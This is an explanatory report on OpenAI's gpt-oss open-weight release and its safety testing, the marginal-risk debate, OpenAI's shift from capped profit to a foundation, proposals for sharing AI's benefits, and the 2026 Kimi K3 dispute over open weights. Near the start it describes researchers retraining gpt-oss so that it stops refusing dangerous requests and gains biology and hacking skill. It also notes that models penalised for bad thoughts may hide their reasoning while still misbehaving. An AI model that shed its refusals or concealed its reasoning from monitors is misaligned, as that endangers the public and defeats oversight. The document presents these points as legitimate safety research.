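OpenAI had therefore done much more to meet the Reddit user's request for weights than the request for research. It did give researchers something unusual to study, because it had not penalised gpt-oss for bad thoughts in its reasoning. Earlier experiments had suggested that such penalties may teach a model to hide those thoughts while still misbehaving. Without them, others could use gpt-oss to develop ways of monitoring what a model is about to do.

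OpenAI kept its best models closed. In its own tests, gpt-oss-120b performed close to o4-mini, one of the smaller reasoning models it sold through its API. Two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b, it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model. Greg Brockman told reporters that OpenAI saw open models as "complementary" to its other products, according to Fortune (2025).

### Retraining the model for harm

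Developers had usually tested the safety of open-weight models by counting how often the models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will modify. They tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b.

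Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker couldn't build an equally good model from scratch but could retrain one. The researchers did the retraining with OpenAI's own tools. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none of them, and it remained about as capable as before. They then trained one version to do better at biology, using a web browser and specialist material, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

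One of the biology tests shows why counting refusals is not enough. On long questions about how to create a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it always refused, but the retrained version scored higher than OpenAI's rough estimate for an expert.

In biology, the retrained model scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it was a point ahead. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests another open model already came close to gpt-oss before retraining. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests and found the retrained model about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of an updated R1 that could also browse the web.

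Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model still performed worse than o3, and neither could break into a simulated computer network without help. The retrained model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level and concluded that gpt-oss was too, even after retraining. Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

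The comparisons have errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those. For biology, they used a non-public version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. They meant it to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. If tricking o3 is difficult in practice, the comparison overstates the danger that already existed and makes gpt-oss look less risky than it was. A real attacker might also have better data than the researchers did.

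OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the text from several biological datasets. After the researchers removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, the two models still did about equally well in biology, even though only gpt-oss had been trained on the halved datasets. Merely reducing the amount of biology in the training data therefore seems to be a weak safeguard.

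### Marginal risk

OpenAI defended the full release of GPT-2, and Zuckerberg defended Llama, with arguments from marginal risk, which compare a model with what people can already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure. Basdevant and colleagues list its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attacker is.
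2. Assess how great the risk is without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that there was too little evidence to measure the marginal risk. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different steps. For example, one researcher might show that a model gives accurate instructions for a phishing attack, while another points out that email filters would catch most of the messages.

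Wallace and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence for one model. They described the attacker precisely, measured the added capability and listed the weaknesses of their tests. They said much less about defences. A score on a biology test doesn't show whether a company that sells DNA would notice a suspicious order, or how long a hospital would take to recognise an outbreak.

Their study also shows that marginal risk can fall while a model stays the same. SecureBio had compared the retrained gpt-oss with an updated R1, the best open model at the time, and found gpt-oss generally better. Before OpenAI finished its own comparisons, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That conclusion would have been harder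 to defend a month earlier, although gpt-oss would have been just as useful to an attacker then.

Such comparisons can justify a series of releases that nobody would approve as a single step. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of biological skill, and a model scoring 90 could guide a novice through making a weapon. Every developer promises to release a model only if it beats the best open one by less than five points. Ten releases that add four points each would bring open models to 90 without anyone breaking the promise. Because the promise doesn't limit the number of releases, it doesn't limit the total increase. Each new model also raises the baseline for the next, so one developer's release helps justify another's.

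Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves, warning that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. They recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss by checking it against the fixed "High" level. In the example, a rule against releasing any model that scores 90 would stop the tenth release, however little it added to the ninth. But a voluntary limit applies only to the developers who adopt it, and they can change it when their competitors haven't adopted it.

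A developer can reasonably reply that it controls only its own release. If attackers can already get almost as much help from Qwen, withholding gpt-oss does little to stop them and deprives everyone else of a useful model. This is a good argument for a developer that can't influence the others, but a poor one for a government, which can make rules for all of them and has to consider the combined effect of all the releases. A regulator could also measure every release against the models available on a fixed date, so that the baseline didn't rise with each new model.

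Small steps in capability are safer than one large step if they give people time to prepare. After each release, companies can repair software flaws and DNA suppliers can improve their checks. In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could attack a simulated network unaided, but thirteen months later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with critical cybersecurity capability. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. If the delay is similar in cybersecurity, defenders will have only a few months after a closed model like Astra appears before anyone can download an equally capable one.

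Release-day comparisons also leave out what people do with a model afterwards. Tse and colleagues use R1 as an example, arguing that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still trick a model into complying. They recommend deciding in advance which conditions will trigger a new evaluation. Nobody can recall the weights by then, but the results can still be used to warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

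### Why OpenAI changed course

Competition best explains the timing. Altman made his remark eleven days after R1 came out, in a conversation partly about R1, and OpenAI announced its plan two months later. Once good reasoning models were free to download, OpenAI gained less by withholding the weights of a model as strong as o4-mini, and developers who built on R1 or Qwen might never become its customers. Fortune (2025) reported in April that DeepSeek looked like the direct cause, but industry insiders also mentioned customers' wishes and OpenAI's shrinking lead.

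OpenAI itself emphasised customer demand. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that start-ups and developers had asked for models they could fine-tune for special tasks, run on their own premises and use without giving up control of their data. OpenAI tried gpt-oss with the French telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake before launch. Customers' needs help to explain why OpenAI chose a permissive licence and made the models small enough to run on a single processor. But Llama had shown since 2023 that many companies wanted such models, so demand doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until 2025.

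National policy probably mattered too, though the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own language. Its launch post said that capable open-weight models "created in the US" would help expand "democratic AI rails", which implied an alternative to Chinese models. The US government published a plan encouraging open-weight models in July 2025, but OpenAI had already announced its decision in March, so the plan could not have caused it. Enthusiasm for open weights at OpenAI also had limits. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

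In the launch post, OpenAI also appealed to its mission of benefiting everyone, arguing that open models lower barriers for poorer countries and small organisations. This is true of a model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. But OpenAI had the same mission throughout the years when it released no language model weights, so the mission can't explain the change. A reduced danger of misuse can't explain it either, because gpt-oss is far more capable than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had withheld in 2020 partly to prevent misuse and had still not released. The new safety tests gave the company a better way to justify a release, but it had not needed R1 to develop them.

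On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, again under Apache 2.0, that sort messages according to a safety policy the developer writes (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A games forum, for example, could use one to flag posts about cheating, and change the rules without retraining the model. Between 9 July and 4 November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6 among its releases, but no open-weight model.

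## How OpenAI proposed to share the benefits of AI

OpenAI kept its best models closed after releasing gpt-oss, so its claim to share the benefits of AI rests mainly on who can use its services, who receives its profits and who makes its decisions. The founders promised in 2015 to distribute AI broadly, and the 2026 trial did not settle what that promise required. Since 2019 OpenAI has offered more specific arrangements, including a cap on investors' profits and a charitable foundation that owns about a quarter of the company.

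### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Microsoft said it was democratising AI when it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings of "democratising AI": wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, wider distribution of its profits, and public influence over its governance. BLOOM is an example of wider participation, because over 1,000 volunteers spent a year developing it.

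Democratic governance of AI could reduce access to it, for example if voters wanted to restrict a model that could design toxins. Seger and colleagues would put democratic governance first, because wider access can do good or harm and the people affected should decide which risks to accept. However, voters in one country may decide for people in others. Seger and colleagues suggest putting such questions to a representative sample of the affected population, which could be drawn from the whole world.

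AI researchers rarely specify what they mean either. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that described their subject as democratisation. In 59% of them, the researchers didn't explain what would bring it about, and in 75% they gave no goal. The goals they did give were mainly wider access and use.

OpenAI has made promises of all four kinds:

| Meaning | What OpenAI has offered | Who decides how far it goes |
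|---|---|---|
| **Use** | A free chatbot, paid services and, in 2026, a promise of access for everyone | OpenAI |
| **Development** | An API, fine-tuning and the gpt-oss weights | OpenAI, except for weights already released |
| **Profits** | A cap on investors' returns until 2025, then a foundation with shares in the company | The foundation's board, under the supervision of two attorneys general |
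| **Governance** | A promise that AI labs won't make the key decisions alone | Not specified |

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. A charity can't sell shares, and an ordinary company would have owed its profits to its shareholders. OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which the non-profit controlled (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors.

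If *I* is the amount invested, *m* the multiple and *R* the total return on the investment, then:

investor's share = the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*

non-profit's share = *R* − *m* × *I*, or nothing if that is negative

TechCrunch used the example of someone who invested $10 million. The cap would take effect only after the investment had returned $1 billion.

| Total return on $10 million | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives |
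|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

A cap this high would not affect most start-ups, and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would become like any other AI company. But OpenAI expected that if it built AGI, it would create far more value than it owed its investors and staff. Nearly all the money would then go to the non-profit.

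OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk to investors fell. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the multiples with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". At a multiple of five, someone who invested $10 million could keep at most $50 million. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the 100-fold round. OpenAI never published all the caps, so outsiders could not calculate how much it had to earn before the public received anything.

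The non-profit also had the power to put the mission before profit. Only a minority of its directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it might change the structure "as the world changes".

### The end of the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit would own shares and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. It would no longer oversee the business, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and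 could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI negotiated with them for almost a year and completed a revised version on 28 October 2025.

The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). Investors now own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

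Whether the public gained or lost from this exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The following table assumes, only for illustration, that all the old caps added up to $1 trillion. It ignores the small stake that the non-profit reportedly held before, and the possible extra shares described below.

| Total value for OpenAI's owners | Non-profit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
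|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation gets more under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes very successful by ordinary standards, but much less if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the cap was meant for. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years (about 17% a year). This would offset some of the loss if profits were enormous, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

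OpenAI's main reply is that the foundation now has money before AGI arrives, whereas a right to profits above the cap yields nothing until profits exceed it. OpenAI also argued that the new structure would let it raise the capital it needed and that the non-profit's resources would grow with the company. A quarter of a company with enough capital to compete may well be worth more than the above-cap profits of a company without it. However, OpenAI had reached a valuation of $157 billion by October 2024 with the caps still in place, so they had evidently not prevented it from raising money, although some investors may have expected it to remove them.

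### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. The most important ones concern control and safety:

- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
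- A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The head of that committee may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

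Delaware imposed similar terms. They gave the foundation more power than OpenAI had first proposed, but less than before, when it could manage the whole business. The rule about considering only the mission doesn't cover prices, lobbying or the choice of customers, which also affect who benefits from AI.

Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition was especially worried that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. California required the foundation to have only one more director from outside the company's board within a year. Directors who mainly care about the company are unlikely to use the foundation's powers against it.

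Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal needs about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes to pass. This is a strong protection today, but it will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares or the foundation sells some of its own.

The coalition also regretted the loss of OpenAI's promise to reserve AGI for the non-profit to govern. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, so the non-profit could have decided not to sell it at all. Under the new agreement, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. The foundation can still stop an unsafe release, but it has no special right to decide what happens to an AGI that is safe and very profitable.

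The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a harsher critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. His reason isn't quite right, because the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. But Altman returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left, which is better evidence for Weissman's conclusion than the reason he gave. Taylor maintained that OpenAI had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and was better for the changes the attorneys general had sought.

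The foundation's safety committee is the best test of this disagreement. It has a clear power and, on paper, must ignore profit. But the warrant gives the foundation a financial reason to want fast growth, and part-time directors can't review complex models without their own staff. The coalition asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and to publish the September 2024 document that defines its powers.

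### What the foundation has spent

The foundation became America's largest charity by assets, though almost all of its wealth was on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's 2025 tax filing. The foundation started the year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or around 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets.

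The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had owned the shares for only two months. It has since given more. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that most private foundations must spend about 5% of their assets a year. Under that rule, it would have to spend over $8 billion a year.

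In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion to health, including open datasets for medical research, and to "AI resilience", meaning defences against the risks of AI. OpenAI gave no timetable. At $1 billion every eight months, the foundation would take almost 17 years to commit the full amount.

The foundation has reasonable grounds for starting slowly. As a new charity, it needs staff to choose good projects, and it would have to sell shares or borrow against them to spend most of its wealth. If the shares keep rising, waiting will also leave it with more to give. But people who are ill or lose their jobs in the meantime don't benefit from a rising share price, and the price could fall. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) links to another EconoTimes report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion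 from September to November, with quarterly results almost 20% below the company's projections.

Not For Private Gain warned that, when choosing projects, the foundation might avoid safety research that could expose faults in OpenAI's models. It might also prefer to fund job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. Such training could both help job seekers and bring OpenAI customers, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the main purpose.

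### Free access, computing power and shares

OpenAI has distributed far more benefit through its free service, which had hundreds of millions of users by 2024, than through grants. A teacher can use the service to prepare lessons immediately, without applying for a grant. Paying customers support this free use, and OpenAI reserves its more powerful tools for them. Seger and colleagues observe that most companies that promise to democratise AI have the same arrangement.

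The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) set a higher standard in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. About two billion people have no internet access, so a free chatbot does not directly benefit them.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions. A family of surgeons in London developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design has since saved at least 250,000 lives in the United States. Drivers needed manufacturers to put the belts in their cars, but they didn't have to own the patent or understand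 the engineering.

One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments for a universal claim to AI's benefits rests on human rights, because the Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of science. They concede that this argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and that AI is not yet necessary for meeting those needs in most cases. Another argument is that inventors depend on earlier knowledge from around the world. This fits language models well, since developers train them on text that millions of people wrote, but it doesn't determine how large anyone's share should be.

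Altman has suggested two ways to share the benefits of AI beyond free access. In a 2024 interview, he wondered whether everyone might receive a portion of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax in their own shares to a public fund, which would pay every adult citizen.

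A slice of computing power would be small at first. If OpenAI divided the 100,000 processors that trained GPT-6 Astra equally among 8 billion people, each person would have one processor for about a second a day. That could answer a question or two but wouldn't replace a salary, and the slice would lose value as computing became cheaper. Shares in a fund would suit people who have little use for AI, because they would receive income from companies that use it. But a government would have to pass the tax, and Altman's plan covered only Americans.

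### "Our principles"

In April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI's work. The first is democratisation, which he defined as resisting AI's tendency to concentrate power. He thought it much better for people to hold power "in a decentralized way" than for a few companies to control superintelligence. OpenAI's goal was therefore to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He also wrote that democratic processes, not just AI labs, should determine key decisions about AI.

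The two halves of this principle concern use and governance, and Altman's text supports the first much better than the second. He named things that OpenAI does to widen access, such as building data centres and lowering costs, but didn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over or who would make it instead. The word "just" also means that the labs can keep a role in every decision.

When people get AI through a company, the company keeps important powers. A person who uses ChatGPT at work can do more than before, but OpenAI sets the price, chooses which requests the model refuses, and can retire a version they rely on. Matt Lane made much the same objection to Zuckerberg's plans for Meta. A billion users would give OpenAI more power, because a single update could change what all of them can do.

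OpenAI is limited by its users, who can switch to Google or Anthropic, and by governments, which can regulate all three companies. Customers who leave can make a company change a price or an irritating policy. They have less influence over decisions that affect people who aren't customers, such as whether to release a model that makes cyberattacks easier. Those decisions need laws, or some other way for outsiders to take part.

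Seger and colleagues describe one such method, representative deliberation. Organisers choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population in age, income and other respects. The group hears experts, discusses the question and makes recommendations. Suppose OpenAI asked such a group of 500 people whether its chatbot should give medical advice to teenagers without telling their parents. Their answer would have a better claim to represent the public than the results of an online survey, which attracts people who already care about the subject. But the public would have no power over the decision if OpenAI were free to ignore the answer.

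*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) presents a scale for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions. Its examples of first steps are Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped to write a model's rules. OpenAI could make Altman's principle testable by naming the decisions it covers and reporting its own position on such a scale.

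Altman's fifth principle, adaptability, makes the promise of access conditional too. He could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and promised to be transparent about changes to the principles. This reservation is sensible because the technology may become dangerous. But it lets OpenAI decide when such a period has begun, which seems to be one of the key decisions that labs shouldn't make alone.

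### When safety limits access

Companies limited access to their models several times in 2026. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations, and OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of models while only selected users could try it. Companies may set such limits for safety, but they may also lack the computing power to serve everyone or want to test a product on a few customers first.

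People can benefit from an AI model without being allowed to use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a model that designs drugs but could also design poisons. A few licensed researchers could use the model, and anyone who was ill could take the resulting medicines. Similarly, if a selected company uses a restricted model to find and repair a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software is safer. But if a bank uses the same model only to protect its own systems, the benefits don't extend to other banks' customers.

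The choice of organisations therefore matters as much as their number. Large firms run important systems and are easier to vet, but they are also the best customers. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains open source software may need the help more and be less able to pay for it.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

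If a lab used its best model only internally, outsiders would depend on the lab to share the benefits another way. OpenAI's mathematics papers show that this can work, because anyone can use a proved theorem. But the lab would choose which problems the model worked on, and could use the model to design better ones or outcompete other businesses. Shares for a foundation, taxes and public oversight would then matter much more than they do while everyone can use similar models. Under such a policy, OpenAI could break its promise about access, possibly for good reasons, while still keeping its promise about profits.

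### The Windfall Clause

A lab that promises to share its profits can change its mind when the profits arrive. In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, most of them at Oxford, proposed *The Windfall Clause* to prevent this. AI firms would sign a binding agreement while huge profits were still unlikely, and would owe a rising percentage of any profits that were large compared with the world economy:

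| Part of the firm's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Percentage the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The researchers gave the example of a firm that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The firm would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total, it would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

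The expected cost to a firm would be low when it signed. O'Keefe and colleagues put it at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance of such profits and discounting future money by 10% a year. Their assumptions seem to imply a figure closer to $1 billion, but either amount is small for a company that hopes to earn trillions. The low expected cost also makes signing easier to defend legally, since American courts judge a corporate donation by what managers could have expected when they agreed to it.

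OpenAI would owe nothing under the clause today. World output is over $110 trillion a year, so payments would start at a profit of more than $110 billion, and OpenAI's entire revenue is $50 billion. The foundation's shares, by contrast, already have value. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so it would get nothing if Anthropic or Google made the windfall, while the clause would apply to every firm that signed it.

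One objection to the clause is that governments should tax such profits instead, so that elected politicians decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that campaigners for the clause need to persuade only one firm at a time rather than a political majority, and that the money could cross borders more easily than tax revenue usually does. They would also reduce a firm's payment if the clause and taxes together became too great a burden.

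They worried more about firms evading the clause through accounting tricks or simply breaking it. OpenAI instead replaced its profit cap openly, before the non-profit had received any large payment under it, and the two attorneys general did not object to the new terms. A windfall clause could be renegotiated in the same way unless the people due to receive the money, or someone acting for them, could refuse.

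### Sharing between countries

Under most of these arrangements, an American company, foundation or government decides what other countries receive. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

In a country whose main language existing models handle badly, cheap access to ChatGPT would help English speakers immediately. A share of AI profits could pay for clinics or schools, but would leave the country dependent on foreign models. Computing power, data and training for engineers would let it build its own model, though this would take some years, and others might worry about what else it could build. Downloadable weights would give it a much quicker start.

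The best choice depends on the motive for sharing. Dennis and colleagues found that some advocates mainly want poorer countries to grow, some want them to control their own technology, and some want to win allies. The last motive is common in the countries that lead in AI. An American official might offer cheap computing power on condition that the recipient buys no Chinese systems. The recipient may still gain, but the supplier can then put pressure on it by threatening to withdraw the service.

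Markets may also provide much of the access to AI without any special programme. In a summary of the same research, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models and that API prices have fallen quickly. This is a good reason not to spend public money on access that companies will soon provide anyway. It applies less to places without reliable electricity or internet connections, where companies expect few paying customers.

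Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for health or farming, while governments negotiate the rest. The open health datasets that the OpenAI Foundation has promised would fit this approach, because scientists in any country could use them without an OpenAI account. The datasets would help most if they included patients from the countries with the least medical data.

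## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

Downloadable weights can give a company or a country a strong AI model without years of training. They became the subject of a political dispute in the United States in July 2026, because the strongest downloadable model came from China. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted the weights by 27 July. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, and more than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons. The two sides agreed on most of the economic benefits and disagreed mainly about whether open weights make people safer.

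### The model and its licence

Moonshot AI designed K3, a language model that also processes images, for long programming and office tasks. In its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap varied by test. The model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 88.3% on a test of command-line work, about level with both rivals. On a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 53.3%. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself. It noted that Anthropic's service had switched to a fallback on over a third of the tasks in one test, which may have lowered Fable's score.

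Most people can use K3 freely, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). In 2025, large companies that used Kimi K2 only had to display the model's name. Like Meta's clause on very large competitors, the new term breaks the Open Source Initiative's rule against excluding any group, though Moonshot consistently calls K3 open-weight rather than open source. The term protects Moonshot from the companies best able to undercut its prices by hosting K3 on their own servers.

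### What US officials considered

Parts of the US government had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models before K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had discussed in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence.
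- Security agencies could publish a warning about the labs, to discourage companies from using their models.
- An executive order could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains to target the models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new opportunity. One of Axios's sources expected slow pressure through procurement rules and threats rather than an outright ban. These measures would change what American companies were willing to host or use, but they would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

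Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, alleged that the company had used Anthropic's models and export-controlled Nvidia chips to train K3. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over the covert kind. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

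China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET). The published weights can't easily settle the matter. K3 might answer like Fable because Moonshot distilled Fable, or because Moonshot and Anthropic trained on similar text. Anthropic's records of who used its service would be better evidence.

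### The letter of 24 July

Two versions of the industry letter have the same date and text but different signatories. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a much longer list that adds Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026) counted 235 companies on it in *Open letters about AI development*. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Google and OpenAI at first abstained, then signed over the weekend.

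The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They did not mention China, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out. The omission let them defend open weights in general without having to defend Moonshot.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He said it would not matter whether that government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. He also feared that criminals would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would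 not prevent this misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be responsible for it.

### Access, competition and control

The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Amodei agreed, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", which costs nothing beyond the computing power needed to run it. That computing cost is considerable for a model as large as K3.

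The signatories expected open weights to lower prices by creating competition among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and software firms. Amodei accepted this "at least for some use cases". However, on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model through one marketplace, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. That price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Prices may fall later, but large hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot, which limits how far they can undercut it.

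Both sides also agreed that open weights give customers more control. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that US export controls had forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer after a disagreement about a security flaw. Customers who had built products on Fable could do nothing about it. A customer running K3 privately would have kept the model, and one renting it could have switched hosts.

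### Whether open weights help defenders

The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and practise their responses. Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders.

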